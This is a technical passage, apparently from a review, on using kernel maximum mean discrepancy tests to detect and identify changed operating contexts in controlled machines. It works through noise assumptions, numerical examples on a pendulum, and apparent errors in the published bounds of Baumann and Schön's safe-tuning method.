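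For short records, the second term can make the bound too large to use. With 2,500 steps of the system with coefficient 0.98, the bound at the 5% level exceeds √2, the MMD's maximum, for every τ, so a test with this threshold could never raise an alarm. The user must also supply τ, and Mirzaei and colleagues admit that the choice rests largely on plausibility when an unknown process is observed through a single trajectory.

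### Whole trajectories as single points

The designer can avoid the problem of dependence within a trajectory by treating each trajectory as one data point. If the pendulum is restarted 20 times under each condition, the test compares 20 trajectories with 20 trajectories. The states within a trajectory may depend on one another in any way, because the test requires independence only between trajectories. The system does not need to mix, and transients are not a problem as long as the starting states follow the same distribution under both conditions.

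The kernel must then measure how similar two paths are. One candidate is the signature kernel, which compares paths through a series of integrals over their coordinates. The first integrals give the total displacement in each coordinate, and the next ones depend on, among other things, which of two coordinates moved first. *The Signature Kernel* (2023) describes the resulting MMD between processes and its use in two-sample tests. According to *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests* (2025), the kernel is characteristic on compact sets of paths of finite length, so the test can distinguish systems that visit the same states in a different order. The signature ignores how fast a path is traversed, so the designer has to add time as a coordinate if speed matters.

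The test needs several runs of each process, and *Signature-based validation of real-world economic scenarios* (2022) requires them to be independent. A permutation test at the 5% level needs at least four runs per condition, because three allow only ten different splits. A robot arm that repeats a short task can collect dozens of runs in an hour. For a machine that runs without interruption, the engineer has to cut one long record into segments separated by gaps whose length depends on how fast the system mixes.

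## What the tests assume about noise

Solowjow and colleagues write that a linear system mixes slowly if its eigenvalues are close to one in magnitude or if its process noise is small. They are right about the eigenvalues, but the claim about noise does not hold for a system that has settled.

For the system x(k+1) = a x(k) + w(k), where the noise w has variance q, the stationary variance is q/(1 − a²). The covariance between states n steps apart is a^n times that, so their correlation is a^n, whatever q is. Dividing all the noise by ten also divides all the states by ten, which amounts to a change of units. With several coordinates, the overall noise level still does not affect the correlations, but the proportions of noise among the coordinates do, because noise that acts mainly on a fast coordinate leaves little slow variation in the data.

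The noise level does affect how long an unusual starting point influences the system. Starting at x₀ leaves an average offset of a^k x₀ after k steps, which is negligible once it is small compared with the stationary spread. In the earlier example with a = 0.98, the offset from a start three standard deviations from the average took about 170 steps to fade. If the noise is ten times smaller, the same starting point takes about 280 steps, and each further tenfold reduction adds another 114. If the system starts at its average, the noise level has no such effect, because after k steps the variance is a fraction 1 − a^(2k) of its final value whatever the noise level.

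Some nonlinear systems mix more slowly when there is little noise. Suppose an arm can rest in either of two positions, and only random pushes carry it over the barrier between them. The average wait for a crossing grows roughly like exp(2h/σ²), where h is the height of the barrier and σ is the strength of the noise. If the exponent is 3, halving σ raises it to 12 and makes the wait about 8,000 times longer. A record of ordinary length then shows only one resting position, so two records of the same arm can look like two contexts if they show different positions.

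Process noise blurs the response, but it also spreads the states over a wider range, which makes the response easier to estimate. In the linear system these two effects cancel, so the standard error of a slope fitted to n steps is about √((1 − a²)/n) at every noise level. Less process noise makes the response easier to estimate only when the controller adds its own excitation, such as a chirp.

### Readings in place of states

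Measurement noise affects the sensor readings but not the motion, unless a controller acts on those readings. Solowjow and colleagues show that their test still works on readings g(X) + ξ and g(Y) + ξ, where g is the sensor and ξ is independent noise, but it then compares the distributions of the readings. Both records must therefore come from the same sensor with the same noise for an alarm to imply that the systems differ.

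The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret, because different systems can produce identical readings. Consider a mass M on a spring of stiffness s with damping d, pushed by a random force of strength σ (white noise). In the stationary distribution, the position has variance σ²/(2ds) and the velocity has variance σ²/(2dM). The position variance does not depend on the mass, so doubling the mass leaves the distribution of positions unchanged, and a test on single position readings can never detect the change. A test on pairs of successive positions can detect it, because the pairs carry information about the velocity. Solowjow and colleagues note that the state cannot always be reconstructed from the readings, and they attribute this to the problem itself, not to their test.

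### What a noisy sensor costs

Normal sensor noise cannot make two different distributions identical, but it can make them very hard to distinguish. Take two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means are one unit apart. With a kernel of width 1, the closed form for normal data gives a squared MMD of

(2/√3) · (1 − e^(−1/6)) ≈ 0.177.

Independent measurement noise of variance 4 raises both variances to 5, and the squared MMD falls to

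(2/√11) · (1 − e^(−1/22)) ≈ 0.027.

The distribution-free threshold at the 5% level falls to the MMD once each sample has about 134 points without the noise, or about 890 with it. The table gives results for other kernel widths. Its last two columns show, for 100 points per sample, the squared MMD divided by the standard deviation that its unbiased estimate has when nothing has changed. This ratio grows in proportion to the number of points.

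| Kernel width | Squared MMD, no noise | Squared MMD, noise variance 4 | Ratio, no noise | Ratio, noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.027 | 23 | 2.9 |
| 2.24 | 0.117 | 0.038 | 32 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.0097 | 0.0086 | 35 | 7.0 |

At width 1, the noise multiplies the data needed by about eight. The median heuristic automatically widens the kernel in proportion to the spread of the readings, here to 2.24, which reduces the factor to less than five. No width recovers the whole loss, because the best test for a shifted mean compares averages, and the noise raises the variance of an average fivefold. The MMD alone is a poor guide to power. At width 10 (last row), the noise barely changes the MMD, but the ratio still falls by a factor of five.

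*Testing and Learning on Distributions with Symmetric Noise Invariance* (Law, Yau and Sejdinovic, 2017) gives an identity that explains the loss. For a kernel that depends only on x − y, the squared MMD is a weighted average of |φ_P(ω) − φ_Q(ω)|² over frequencies ω, where φ_P(ω) = E exp(iωx) is the characteristic function of P. Adding independent noise multiplies both characteristic functions by that of the noise. For normal noise of variance r, this multiplies each squared difference by exp(−rω²), so differences at high frequencies, which correspond to fine detail, shrink most. A Gaussian kernel of width γ on the noisy readings acts like one of width √(γ² + 2r) on the clean ones, multiplied by γ/√(γ² + 2r). In the example, the width is 3 and the factor is one third.

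A margin between contexts, such as the one Baumann and Schön use, depends on the sensor for the same reason. With a margin of 0.1 on the squared MMD, the two distributions in the example count as different contexts with a perfect sensor but as the same context with the noisy one. Baumann and Schön's equation for the dynamics has no noise term, and their assumption about noise covers measured rewards and safety constraints, not the states that the MMD compares.

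Sensor noise also interferes with the choice of the time shift. Suppose the state has variance 1 and coefficient 0.98, and the sensor adds independent noise of variance 4. The correlation between neighbouring readings is only about 0.2. With 250 trajectories, a correlation test stops detecting dependence at a gap of about 24 steps, compared with 103 for the exact states. But the remaining correlations fade slowly and add up, so a comparison of averages at the 5% level has a false alarm rate of about 13% for noisy readings 24 steps apart, compared with 8% for exact states 103 steps apart.

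Fast sampling can reduce this kind of noise, although it adds almost no information about the state. Averaging ten successive readings cuts the noise variance to a tenth and keeps 94% of the state's variance. A detector that thins its data benefits from averaging each retained point with a few neighbouring readings, provided it treats both records the same way.

### Records with different noise

Noise that differs between the records is a bigger problem than noise they share, because it causes false alarms. In the pendulum example, sensor noise that raises the standard deviation of the speed readings from 1 to 1.3 rad/s looks the same as a pole that wobbles more widely, and 400 independent readings are more than enough to trigger the alarm.

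Law and colleagues drew two simulated samples from the same skewed five-dimensional distribution, added normal noise to each, and ran the mean embedding test, a fast relative of the MMD test. Over 1,000 repetitions, the test rejected the null hypothesis far too often, even when the noise levels differed only slightly.

Two proposed tests are designed to ignore symmetric noise. The first uses the differences between paired readings, X − Y. If the underlying distributions are equal and each sample has its own symmetric noise, X − Y and Y − X have the same distribution. The test computes X − Y on one half of the pairs and Y − X on the other, then compares the halves with a two-sample test. This kept the false alarm rate at 5% even for large differences in noise, but it halves the sample size. The second test divides each characteristic function by its absolute value, which cancels any noise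 with a positive characteristic function, such as normal noise. It had more power at low noise levels but raised too many false alarms at high ones, because the permutation threshold still depends on the noise.

Both are risky for a balancing pole. If the pole sways symmetrically about the upright position with either weight, X − Y is symmetric even when the amount of sway differs, so the paired test cannot detect the change in weight. Law and colleagues acknowledge that their tests miss differences confined to symmetric components. They consider such cases unlikely in complex real data, but these cases are normal for a machine under linear feedback near its set point. Recording the sensor at rest before each run and comparing the noise levels directly is a safer way to rule out a change in the sensor.

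### Why the conditional test needs a bound on the noise

An MMD test with a bounded kernel needs no assumption about the shape of the noise. The conditional test of Massiani and colleagues does, because it estimates an average response, and a few extreme errors can move an average a long way. Their theorem requires sub-Gaussian noise. In one dimension, noise η is sub-Gaussian with scale ρ if

E exp(tη) ≤ exp(ρ²t²/2) for every number t.

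It follows that errors larger than s occur with probability at most 2 exp(−s²/(2ρ²)). Normal noise with standard deviation ρ meets the condition, and so does any mean-zero error that never exceeds ρ in size. (Massiani and colleagues print the condition without the ½. Their threshold formula fits the version with it, so this is probably a misprint.)

The condition takes this form because the proof controls the accumulated noise through its exponential. The user also has to supply ρ, since it multiplies the noise term in the threshold. In the earlier comparison of the slopes 0.5 and 0.9, exact values of ρ gave a threshold of 0.34. Doubling both values as a precaution raises the threshold to 0.58, and the test then almost never detects the true difference of 0.4. Halving the exact values lowers the threshold to about 0.22, which voids the guarantee but would rarely cause a false alarm in a single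 test, because the bound is so conservative.

Measurement noise causes a different problem because it also corrupts the state from which the test predicts. Suppose x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + w(k) and the sensor adds noise of variance 1. If the state has variance 1, a regression of each reading on the previous one gives a slope of 0.9 × 1/(1 + 1) = 0.45. If stronger random pushes raise the state's variance to 9, the slope becomes 0.9 × 9/(9 + 1) = 0.81. The machine's average response is the same in both runs, but with enough data the test reports a difference. The theorem does not cover this case because the error in the next reading does not have mean zero given the current reading. Massiani and colleagues do not show how large this effect is in practice, because their comparison with Hu and Lei's test and their monitoring experiment both have noise in the response but exact recorded inputs.

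### Noise that breaks the assumptions

**Heavy tails.** A loose cable can produce isolated readings far outside the normal range. With a Gaussian kernel, replacing one of m points changes the MMD by at most √2/m, or 0.0035 for 400 points. With an unbounded kernel, the change has no such limit. According to *MONK* (2018), a single outlier can then ruin the usual estimate, and the paper instead uses medians of averages over blocks of data. An outlier can also distort the test through preprocessing. One reading of 100 among 100 readings with standard deviation 1 raises the sample's standard deviation to about 10, so rescaling by it makes the kernel ten times too wide for the ordinary readings. The interquartile range is a better scale.

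The conditional test with a linear kernel is far more vulnerable to a single false reading. In a 400-step record of the system with slope 0.5, one reading that jumps to 100 lowers the fitted slope to about 0.02. The false reading also counts as strong evidence about distant states, so the error bound narrows from 0.21|x| to about 0.04|x|. Comparing this record with a clean one from the same system then raises a false alarm. A Gaussian kernel would confine the error to states near the false reading, but noise with tails as heavy as Student's t has no valid ρ, so the guarantee fails for any kernel.

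Noise may depend on the state. For example, a camera may locate an object less accurately the faster the object moves. An MMD test tolerates this if the machine visits the same states in both records. A new controller may take the machine to different states, and then even a test on the errors of a perfect model can raise an alarm. The conditional test allows the noise to vary with the state, but a single ρ has to cover the noisiest state, which makes the threshold unnecessarily high elsewhere.

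Solowjow and colleagues assume that sensor noise is independent from one reading to the next. If it is correlated, the readings can stay correlated for longer than the states do. Suppose the state follows a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9, and the sensor noise follows one with coefficient 0.99 and a tenth of the state's variance. After 28 steps, the correlation between states has fallen to 0.05, but the correlation between readings is still 0.12. An engineer therefore has to estimate the time shift from readings, not from a model of the machine. For the conditional test, correlated process noise biases the fitted response. If the true slope is 0.5 and the disturbance, say from gusts of wind, also has coefficient 0.5, the fitted slope is (0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Two records with the same kind of gusts share this bias, but longer gusts change it, so a day with longer gusts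 looks like a new context.

Sensor drift, such as an offset that rises slowly with temperature, makes the readings nonstationary, and if the offset drifts without limit, no time shift exists. An offset of 0.2 rad/s in a speed sensor has the same effect on an MMD test as the weight in the earlier example, which the test detected about 70% of the time with 400 independent points. The conditional test can be less sensitive to an offset. If x(k+1) = a x(k) + w(k) and every reading is too high by b, the fitted response shifts by only (1 − a)b, which is 0.004 for a = 0.98 and b = 0.2. Comparing increments between readings removes a constant offset but doubles the variance of independent sensor noise.

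### Tests that allow for bad data

Isolated faults are the easiest to handle with a guarantee. In *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, Schrab and Kim (2024) assume that up to r of the points may have been replaced by arbitrary values, even by an adversary who has seen the data. A permutation test can then exceed its intended false alarm rate, because the corrupted points are no longer exchangeable with the others. They restore the rate by adding 2rΔ to the permutation threshold, where Δ is the most that one point can change the statistic.

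For the MMD with a Gaussian kernel and m points per sample, Δ is √2/m. With 50 points, the threshold for normal data is about 0.22 on the scale of the MMD. Allowing for one bad point raises it to 0.28, and allowing for five raises it to 0.50. The two distributions one unit apart have an MMD of 0.42, so the test still detects the difference when it allows for one bad point but usually misses it when it allows for five. More data help only if the share of bad points falls. If r is always 6% of m, the threshold always rises by 0.17, which is more than the MMD of 0.164 that remains after measurement noise of variance 4. Schrab and Kim prove that their test is minimax optimal, so the loss of power is largely unavoidable for a test with this guarantee. They also require the uncorrupted data to be exchangeable, so the detector still has to account for dependence in time.

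Mislabelling can also contaminate the records, for instance when the robot picks up the load halfway through the deployment record. If a share ε of that record still comes from the reference context, the MMD is multiplied by 1 − ε and its square by (1 − ε)². *Partial identification of kernel based two sample tests with mismeasured data* (2023) studies the case where a known share of one sample ends up in the other, and finds that the plain MMD estimate is then unreliable without strong further assumptions.

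Checking some of the data by hand can help correct for contamination. In *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*, Gligić and Farahi (2026) start with a rough score indicating whether each point is genuine, plus a small random subset with verified labels. They weight all points by their scores, then use the verified subset to estimate and subtract the error this causes. With a bounded kernel, the corrected estimate approaches the MMD of the clean data as the verified subset grows, provided enough genuine points remain. This holds for any contaminant, however poor the scores are. A robot laboratory could apply the method to recordings with occasional knocks. But the method assumes independent data, and it estimates a distance without supplying a threshold for a test.

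None of these corrections suits a small offset, because it changes every reading. To allow for it, r would have to equal the full number of points, and Schrab and Kim's test would then never reject. Liu and Briol (2025), in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, address the related problem of testing data against a model that is only approximately right. They show that existing kernel tests are not robust to mild perturbations of the model, and they ask instead whether the data could come from such a perturbation. A detector can similarly tolerate any MMD below a fixed value. In the pendulum example, a detector with a tolerance of 0.09 would ignore a sensor drift of 0.2 rad/s, but it would also miss the weight that shifts the average speed by the same amount.

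## Identifying which context the system is in

A test against one reference record can show that the machine has changed, but a controller with several stored policies also has to choose among them. To do so, it needs a library with one record for each known context, all recorded under the same controller and excitation.

Baumann and Schön attached such a library to SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by experiment while avoiding settings that might fail. SafeOpt chooses a parameter vector a (for the pendulum, one feedback gain), then measures a reward f(a, c) and one or more safety functions g(a, c) that must not fall below zero. It uses these measurements to estimate which untried vectors are safe with high probability. Both f and g depend on the context c, so if the context is mislabeled, SafeOpt bases this estimate on data from a different pendulum.

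Identifying the weight by experiment takes time and wears the hardware, so the algorithm first tries to recognise it from a photograph y:

1. For each known context c, compute an estimate p̂_c(y) of the probability that the photograph shows c, and a bound Δp_c(y) on the error of that estimate.
2. If p̂_c(y) − Δp_c(y) exceeds a chosen level p_safe for some context, return that context.
3. Otherwise run the identification experiment, and return the first stored context whose squared MMD to the new record lies below the threshold, or a new context if there is none.

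Each identification by experiment also gives the classifier another labelled photograph, so the need for experiments should decline over time.

### The assumptions and the minimum gap

The guarantee depends on six assumptions. The first two, from SafeOpt, are that f and g have bounded norm in a kernel's function space and that the noise in their measurements is sub-Gaussian. Third, the user knows at least one parameter vector that is safe in every context, with probability at least 1 − δ_safe. Fourth, the records are stationary, and there is a time shift a* after which two thinned records from one context have only a small probability ε of differing by more than a threshold. Fifth, the true probability of each context varies smoothly with the photograph, with a known bound Γ on its squared norm. Sixth, the photograph carries no information about safety beyond what the context gives.

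The fixed margin between contexts is a minimum gap η: two conditions count as different contexts only if the squared MMD between their distributions exceeds it. Proposition 1 sets η at twice the threshold T, which for r retained points and a kernel with values between 0 and K gives

η = 2T = 4√(2K/r) · (1 + √(2 ln(2/δ))).

The threshold and the gap use slightly different values of δ, which matters below. If the estimate is never off by more than T, two records from the same context give an estimate below T. Records from different contexts have a true value above 2T, so their estimate stays above T. The gap has to be twice the threshold because the estimate can err in both directions.

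Theorem 2 then states that each tuning experiment is safe with probability at least

(1 − δ_safe) · p_safe · (1 − δ_class) · (1 − δ_MMD),

where δ_class and δ_MMD are the error probabilities of the classifier's bound and of the identification. If the program identifies the context by experiment, the factors p_safe and 1 − δ_class drop out.

### Results on the pendulum

On the real pendulum, a random number generator chose between no weight and two different weights before each experiment. To find the time shift, Baumann and Schön recorded two independent trajectories per context and increased the gap between retained samples until the MMD between the two trajectories stayed small. This took a gap of about 50 steps. With this shift, the program identified the context correctly in every identification experiment, and the pole never fell.

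The classifier, which used photographs reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels, learned slowly. With all 312 photographs, its confidence for weight two exceeded 70%. It misclassified some test photographs, especially when it had trained on few photographs, but its error bounds were wide in those cases. On two public image collections, handwritten digits and German traffic signs, 10,000 training images were enough for confident decisions about some digits and signs but not others.

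The comparison with plain SafeOpt was done in simulation, with a noisy reading of the weight's height in place of the photograph and p_safe set to 0.8. Each experiment lasted 2,500 samples at 200 Hz, or 12.5 seconds. A thousand iterations of SafeOpt alone therefore take about three and a half hours, and identifying the context before every iteration doubles this to seven. The classifier reduced the extra time. Plain SafeOpt failed 55 times, while both versions with identification always recovered the true context and avoided these failures.

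This is good evidence that ignoring the context is dangerous and that identification works on this machine. It doesn't test Theorem 2, because with all three δ at 5% and p_safe at 0.8, the theorem guarantees safety with a probability of only 69% per experiment, which would allow about 314 failures in 1,000. Zero failures in 1,000 independent runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

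A second simulation used five weights with heights of 1, 2, 2.5, 2.75 and 2.875, and height readings with a standard deviation of 0.1. Baumann and Schön ran 2,000 experiments at each of five values of p_safe between 0.5 and 0.9. A higher value reduced misclassifications but left more cases to identification experiments. Even at 0.5, the classifier made no errors on the widely separated heights, but it made relatively many at 2.75. Some of these errors are unavoidable because 2.5 and 2.875 are so close to 2.75. If the five weights are equally common, even a perfect classifier never gives 2.75 a probability above 72%, so at p_safe = 0.8 this weight should always require an experiment.

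### Fifty points cannot meet the required gap

The experiments on the pendulum retained 50 points per record. With K = 1 and δ = 5%, the formula for the gap gives

η = 4 × 0.2 × 3.72 ≈ 2.97.

The squared MMD cannot exceed 2, so no two conditions qualify as different contexts, and Proposition 1 is only vacuously true. With 50 points, lowering η to 2 would require accepting an error probability of 65%.

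The threshold, half of η, is about 1.49. The speed of a balanced pole has a mean near zero. With a Gaussian kernel of height 1, the squared MMD between two normal distributions with mean zero is at most 1, however different their spreads. A program that applied this threshold to 50 such speeds would therefore match nearly every record to the first context in its library. The correct identifications must have come from a lower threshold, a kernel on another scale, or choosing the closest record.

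Baumann and Schön examine the gap in an appendix and conclude that 2,500 samples are enough to guarantee that weight two can be distinguished from either of the other conditions, while distinguishing no weight from weight one with the same guarantee would take about 350,000. They add that 2,500 samples nevertheless sufficed in practice. With a kernel of height 1, the first conclusion is possible only if r counts all 2,500 raw samples, as though they had not been thinned. The required gap in squared MMD is then 0.42. This is still demanding, because if the kernel width follows from the median heuristic, a squared MMD of 0.42 between two normally distributed speeds with mean zero means that one pole sways about ten times as widely as the other.

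If 350,000 is also a value of r, the squared MMD between no weight and weight one is about 0.036. Keeping only every 50th sample would then require 17.5 million raw samples, or a full day of recording at 200 Hz.

Much of this demand arises because Proposition 1 applies a bound for the MMD to the squared MMD. The proposition's one-sentence proof combines the definition of a context with a result cited as Theorem 3 of Solowjow and colleagues. Theorem 3 in their 2020 paper is about kernels that can detect joint dependence and contains no finite-sample bound, so the citation probably refers to a different version or result.

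The guarantee is easy to correct. The estimated MMD is the length of the difference between two estimated mean embeddings, so its error is at most the length of the error in that difference. Gretton and colleagues' distribution-free threshold for the MMD, here called B, bounds this length even when the distributions differ. A threshold of B and a gap of 2B, both for the MMD itself, therefore limit each kind of error to α. With 50 independent points and α = 5%, B is 0.69 and the gap is 1.38, just below the maximum of √2. The corrected guarantee is therefore no longer empty, but it covers only contexts whose records hardly overlap. With larger samples, the gap falls to an MMD of 0.19 (a squared MMD of 0.036) at about 2,700 retained points instead of 350,000. Recording 2,700 points at the same thinning takes 11 minutes.

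The printed formula also averages error probabilities that it should add. It sets

δ_MMD = (δ′ + 2ε)/3,

where δ′ belongs to the threshold and ε to the assumption about thinned records. Three things can go wrong, and the probability that at least one of them does can be as high as the sum of their probabilities. With δ′ = 5% and ε = 1%, the sum is 7% and the average 2.3%. If ε is zero, the formula turns a bound that may fail 5% of the time into one that supposedly fails 1.7% of the time, although nothing about the test has changed. A union bound, δ_MMD = δ′ + 2ε, repairs this at little cost because δ enters the threshold only through a logarithm.

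### What the photograph can and cannot replace

The classifier applies kernel ridge regression to labels. For each context, a past photograph is labeled 1 if it belongs to that context and 0 otherwise, and the fitted value at a new photograph y is p̂_c(y). The error bound accounts for three sources of error: having few photographs near y, using labels that are single outcomes rather than probabilities, and having some wrong labels because the identification failed. The part of the bound for the first source has the form √Γ · ϱ(y), where ϱ(y) measures how well past photographs cover y, like σ(v) in the conditional test. The main advance over earlier results for such classifiers is that this bound is local. Earlier results bound the average error over all images, which leads the user to trust either every decision or none.

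Two constants in the bound appear to be wrong. Baumann and Schön treat a label minus its mean as sub-Gaussian with a scale of at most 1/4. But a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a standard deviation of 1/2, and a sub-Gaussian scale can't be smaller than the standard deviation. The square of the scale is at most 1/4, so the part of the bound for random labels should be twice as large.

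The other error concerns wrong labels. The bound includes the term (1 − δ_MMD) times the value that the regression would predict if every label were 1. The factor should probably be δ_MMD, because a label is wrong with probability at most δ_MMD. Near past photographs the predicted value is about 1, so with δ_MMD = 5% the factor (1 − δ_MMD) makes the error bound at least 0.95. Then p̂_c(y) − Δp_c(y) can hardly rise above 0.05, and the photograph never replaces an experiment. The reported intervals become much narrower than 0.95, which also suggests that the factor should be δ_MMD.

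The algorithm can also miss a new context when an object looks like a familiar one, whatever constant is chosen. For example, a photograph of a hollow copy of weight two lies close to many photographs of weight two, so the classifier is confident and the algorithm skips the one experiment that would reveal the new context. Baumann and Schön note that an image does not in general determine an object's weight. Their fifth assumption allows for ambiguous images but requires the mix of objects to stay the same between training and use. Occasionally running an identification experiment at random, even when the classifier is confident, would limit how long such an error can last.

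### When a match is ambiguous

A match is only a failure to reject the null hypothesis that the two distributions are the same. Supporting a match requires an equivalence test, which starts from the null hypothesis that the distributions are at least some distance d apart and supports the match if it rejects that hypothesis. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) covers such tests, and *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) derives both kinds of test from Gretton and colleagues' bounds. With the bound B above, a program may report that two contexts are less than d apart if the estimated MMD is below d − B.

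This requirement is hard to meet with short records. For 50 normally distributed points from a single context, the estimated MMD is usually below 0.22, so the test will usually confirm a match only if d is about 0.91 or more. Two normal distributions with equal spread reach that distance when their means are 2.8 standard deviations apart, so a confirmed match at this sample size rules out only large differences.

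When the current record is short, it limits how much a longer library record can lower the test threshold. *Limits of quantum generative models with classical sampling hardness* (2025) extends the threshold for the unbiased squared MMD to samples of different sizes m and l, but prints K√(8 ln(1/α)/(m + l)). The bounds in its proof lead instead to K√(8(1/m + 1/l) ln(1/α)). With 50 current points, 10,000 library points and α = 5%, the printed formula gives 0.05K and the corrected one 0.69K. With only 50 points on each side, the corrected threshold is 0.98K, so a library record 200 times longer lowers it by less than a third.

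Several stored contexts may have an MMD below the threshold at once. Baumann and Schön's algorithm returns the first one it finds, so the result depends on the order of the library. Choosing the context with the smallest MMD avoids this, and Solowjow and colleagues labelled their gait recordings that way. However, this rule always selects a stored context, so it cannot detect a new one. A program can combine the two rules by accepting the closest context only if its MMD is below the threshold.

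A more cautious program keeps the set of all contexts that the test does not reject. If the current context is in the library, this set contains it with probability at least 1 − α, however many contexts are stored, because only the test against the true context must avoid a rejection. An empty set indicates a new context. If the set has several members, the program can choose a policy that is safe for all of them or collect more data.

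To name a single context with a guarantee, the program must correct for the number of contexts in its library, because all the wrong contexts must lie above the threshold and the right one below it. With 20 contexts and a total error of 5%, each comparison may fail only 0.25% of the time. This raises the factor in brackets in Baumann and Schön's threshold from 3.7 to 4.7, and keeping the same gap takes about 57% more data.

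When the machine can restart, repeated records avoid both the conservative bounds and the problem of dependence in time. Suppose the library holds 19 independent records of a context, which take about four minutes to collect at 12.5 seconds each. The program adds the new record, scores each of the 20 by its average MMD to the other 19, and reports a new context if the new record scores highest. If the new record comes from the same context, this happens at most 5% of the time (ties aside), whatever the dependence within a record. The test therefore controls the false alarm rate for one context, but its power still depends on how different the contexts are.

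### Gradual change

A worn bearing or a draining tank changes the dynamics gradually, and judgments about whether two conditions are the same context then become inconsistent. Suppose the pole's speed is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation that grows from 1 to 1.3 to 1.6 rad/s. With a kernel of width 1, the squared MMD is 0.014 between the first and second conditions, 0.009 between the second and third, and 0.045 between the first and third. If the limit is 0.02, the second condition matches both of the others, but the first and third don't match each other.

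If the program replaces the stored record with the latest matching one, the context label stays the same indefinitely as the machine wears, and a policy tuned on a new machine stays in use on a worn one. If the program keeps the original record, it will eventually declare a new context, even though nothing abrupt happened to the machine at that moment. Keeping the original is safer because it limits the total change under one label.

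Baumann and Schön argue that small changes do not justify learning a new policy. That is sensible for performance, but their safety theorem assumes that g(a, c) is fixed within a context. A machine whose squared MMD from the stored record is below η may still have different safety limits. For example, a gain that is barely stable for one weight can be unstable for a slightly heavier one. The MMD measures how much the distribution of speeds has changed, and the loss of safety need not be proportional to that change.

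### The need for a controller that is safe everywhere

The identification experiment begins before the context is known, so it needs a controller that works in every context. Baumann and Schön admit that this assumption may seem strong, but they point out that even a controller that performs very badly is enough. For example, a mobile robot that must avoid obstacles on unknown surfaces could use a controller that barely moves it.

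For an unstable system there may be no such controller. Take x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + b u(k) with the feedback u(k) = −F x(k). The system is stable if 1.2 − bF lies between −1 and 1. For b = 1, this requires a gain F between 0.2 and 2.2. If a heavy load reduces b to 0.1, F must lie between 2 and 22, so only gains between 2 and 2.2 work in both cases. At b = 0.09, no gain works in both. The designer would then need another source of information about the load before the machine starts to move.

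The experiment also adds a chirp to the controller. The third assumption covers only the parameter vector, so the designer has to check separately that the machine is safe with the chirp added. The chirp also conflicts with the fourth assumption. Its frequency changes during the record, which changes the distribution of the states, so the record is not stationary. The comparison is still fair if every record contains the same complete sweep, but the theory for identically distributed points does not cover this case.

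Cautious identification experiments can hide important differences between contexts. A car creeping along behaves much the same on dry and wet roads, but the two surfaces call for different policies at high speed. The gap η depends on the controller and excitation as well as the machine, so two surfaces can differ by less than η in the identification experiment and by far more in normal operation. More informative excitation would help. Baumann and Schön cite an earlier method for identifying contexts by experiment, but they chose the MMD because the earlier method has no formal guarantee of finding the right context.

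Massiani and colleagues' conditional test could remove the need for one common controller, because it compares the system's responses to the same state and input. A library that uses this test could accept records from ordinary operation, provided the current record and each stored one cover some of the same states and inputs.

### Learned encoders and libraries of situations

Other methods need no separate experiment and infer the context from the last few transitions while the machine does its job. *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2020) proposed an early model of this type, CaDM. An encoder network turns recent state changes and the accompanying actions into a vector z. A second network predicts the next state from the current state, the action and z, and a third predicts the current state from the next one.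 Training adjusts all three so that a single z gives good predictions over several future steps. The backward prediction should keep z from fitting only the forward dynamics of the training contexts.

The tests used simulated machines whose masses, lengths or working motors changed from one episode to the next. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, with body masses moderately outside the training range, an ensemble of probabilistic networks had an average return of 2,020 without CaDM's encoder and 7,087 with it. The encoder's benefit went beyond supplying past transitions as extra input, since a simple network that received them without an encoder did worse than the same network without them (761 against 1,027).

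The gains from the encoder were uneven. On a simulated humanoid under the most extreme changes, the ensemble earned 815 with the encoder and 810 without it, a negligible difference compared with the variation between the five runs. Even on HalfCheetah, the return with the encoder fell from 8,264 within the training range to 4,662 at the extremes. Lee and colleagues also plotted the vectors z for a cart with a pole, and contexts with different parameters formed separate groups. This suggests that z carries information about the context, but CaDM has no threshold or other way to report that a context matches none of those seen in training. The encoder still produces a z for a load far outside the training range, and the model makes a prediction from it.

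For continuous conditions such as payload, a vector works better than a label. Conditions don't have to differ by a minimum amount, and the model can apply what it learned at one load to similar loads. A library of labelled contexts is more useful when the program must decide whether it may reuse a particular policy, or when an engineer wants to know which condition recurred.

*Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (Murillo-González and Liu, 2025) defines a robot's situation as the joint distribution of its recent transitions. As the robot moves, a changepoint method estimates this distribution and detects when it changes. The program then converts the distribution into a discrete symbol through its cumulant generating function, the logarithm of the average of exp(t·x), whose derivatives at t = 0 give the mean and covariance. A single dynamics model takes the symbol as an additional input.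 No one has to label the situations beforehand or fit a separate model for each one.

The training data come from the robot's own motion sensors. Murillo-González and Liu contrast this with Rapid Motor Adaptation, a two-stage training method from 2021. An encoder first receives environmental factors that only a simulator can supply, and a second network then learns to reproduce the encoder's output from past states and actions.

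They tested their method on a ground vehicle, both in simulation and on real unstructured terrain, and on a simulated quadrotor in randomly changing wind. They report that the models with symbols needed substantially less data and outperformed reinforcement-learning baselines and physics-based controllers, and that the planners drove more safely. These results measure the performance of the whole system, not the probability that a symbol is right, which Baumann and Schön try to bound.

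The joint distribution of transitions also depends on how the robot drives. Murillo-González and Liu define a situation to include the robot's own state as well as its surroundings, so they would not count a new symbol on a steep turn as an error. An unnecessary symbol does little harm in a shared dynamics model, since it only divides the data more finely. But in a library of policies, it would cause the machine to start learning a controller it already has.

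## Testing repeatedly while the system runs

A false alarm rate of 5% applies to a single test, but a controller that runs all day must test again every few seconds. If nothing has changed, 60 independent tests at 5% produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Sixty tests take 12.5 minutes if one runs every 12.5 seconds, the length of Baumann and Schön's identification experiment.

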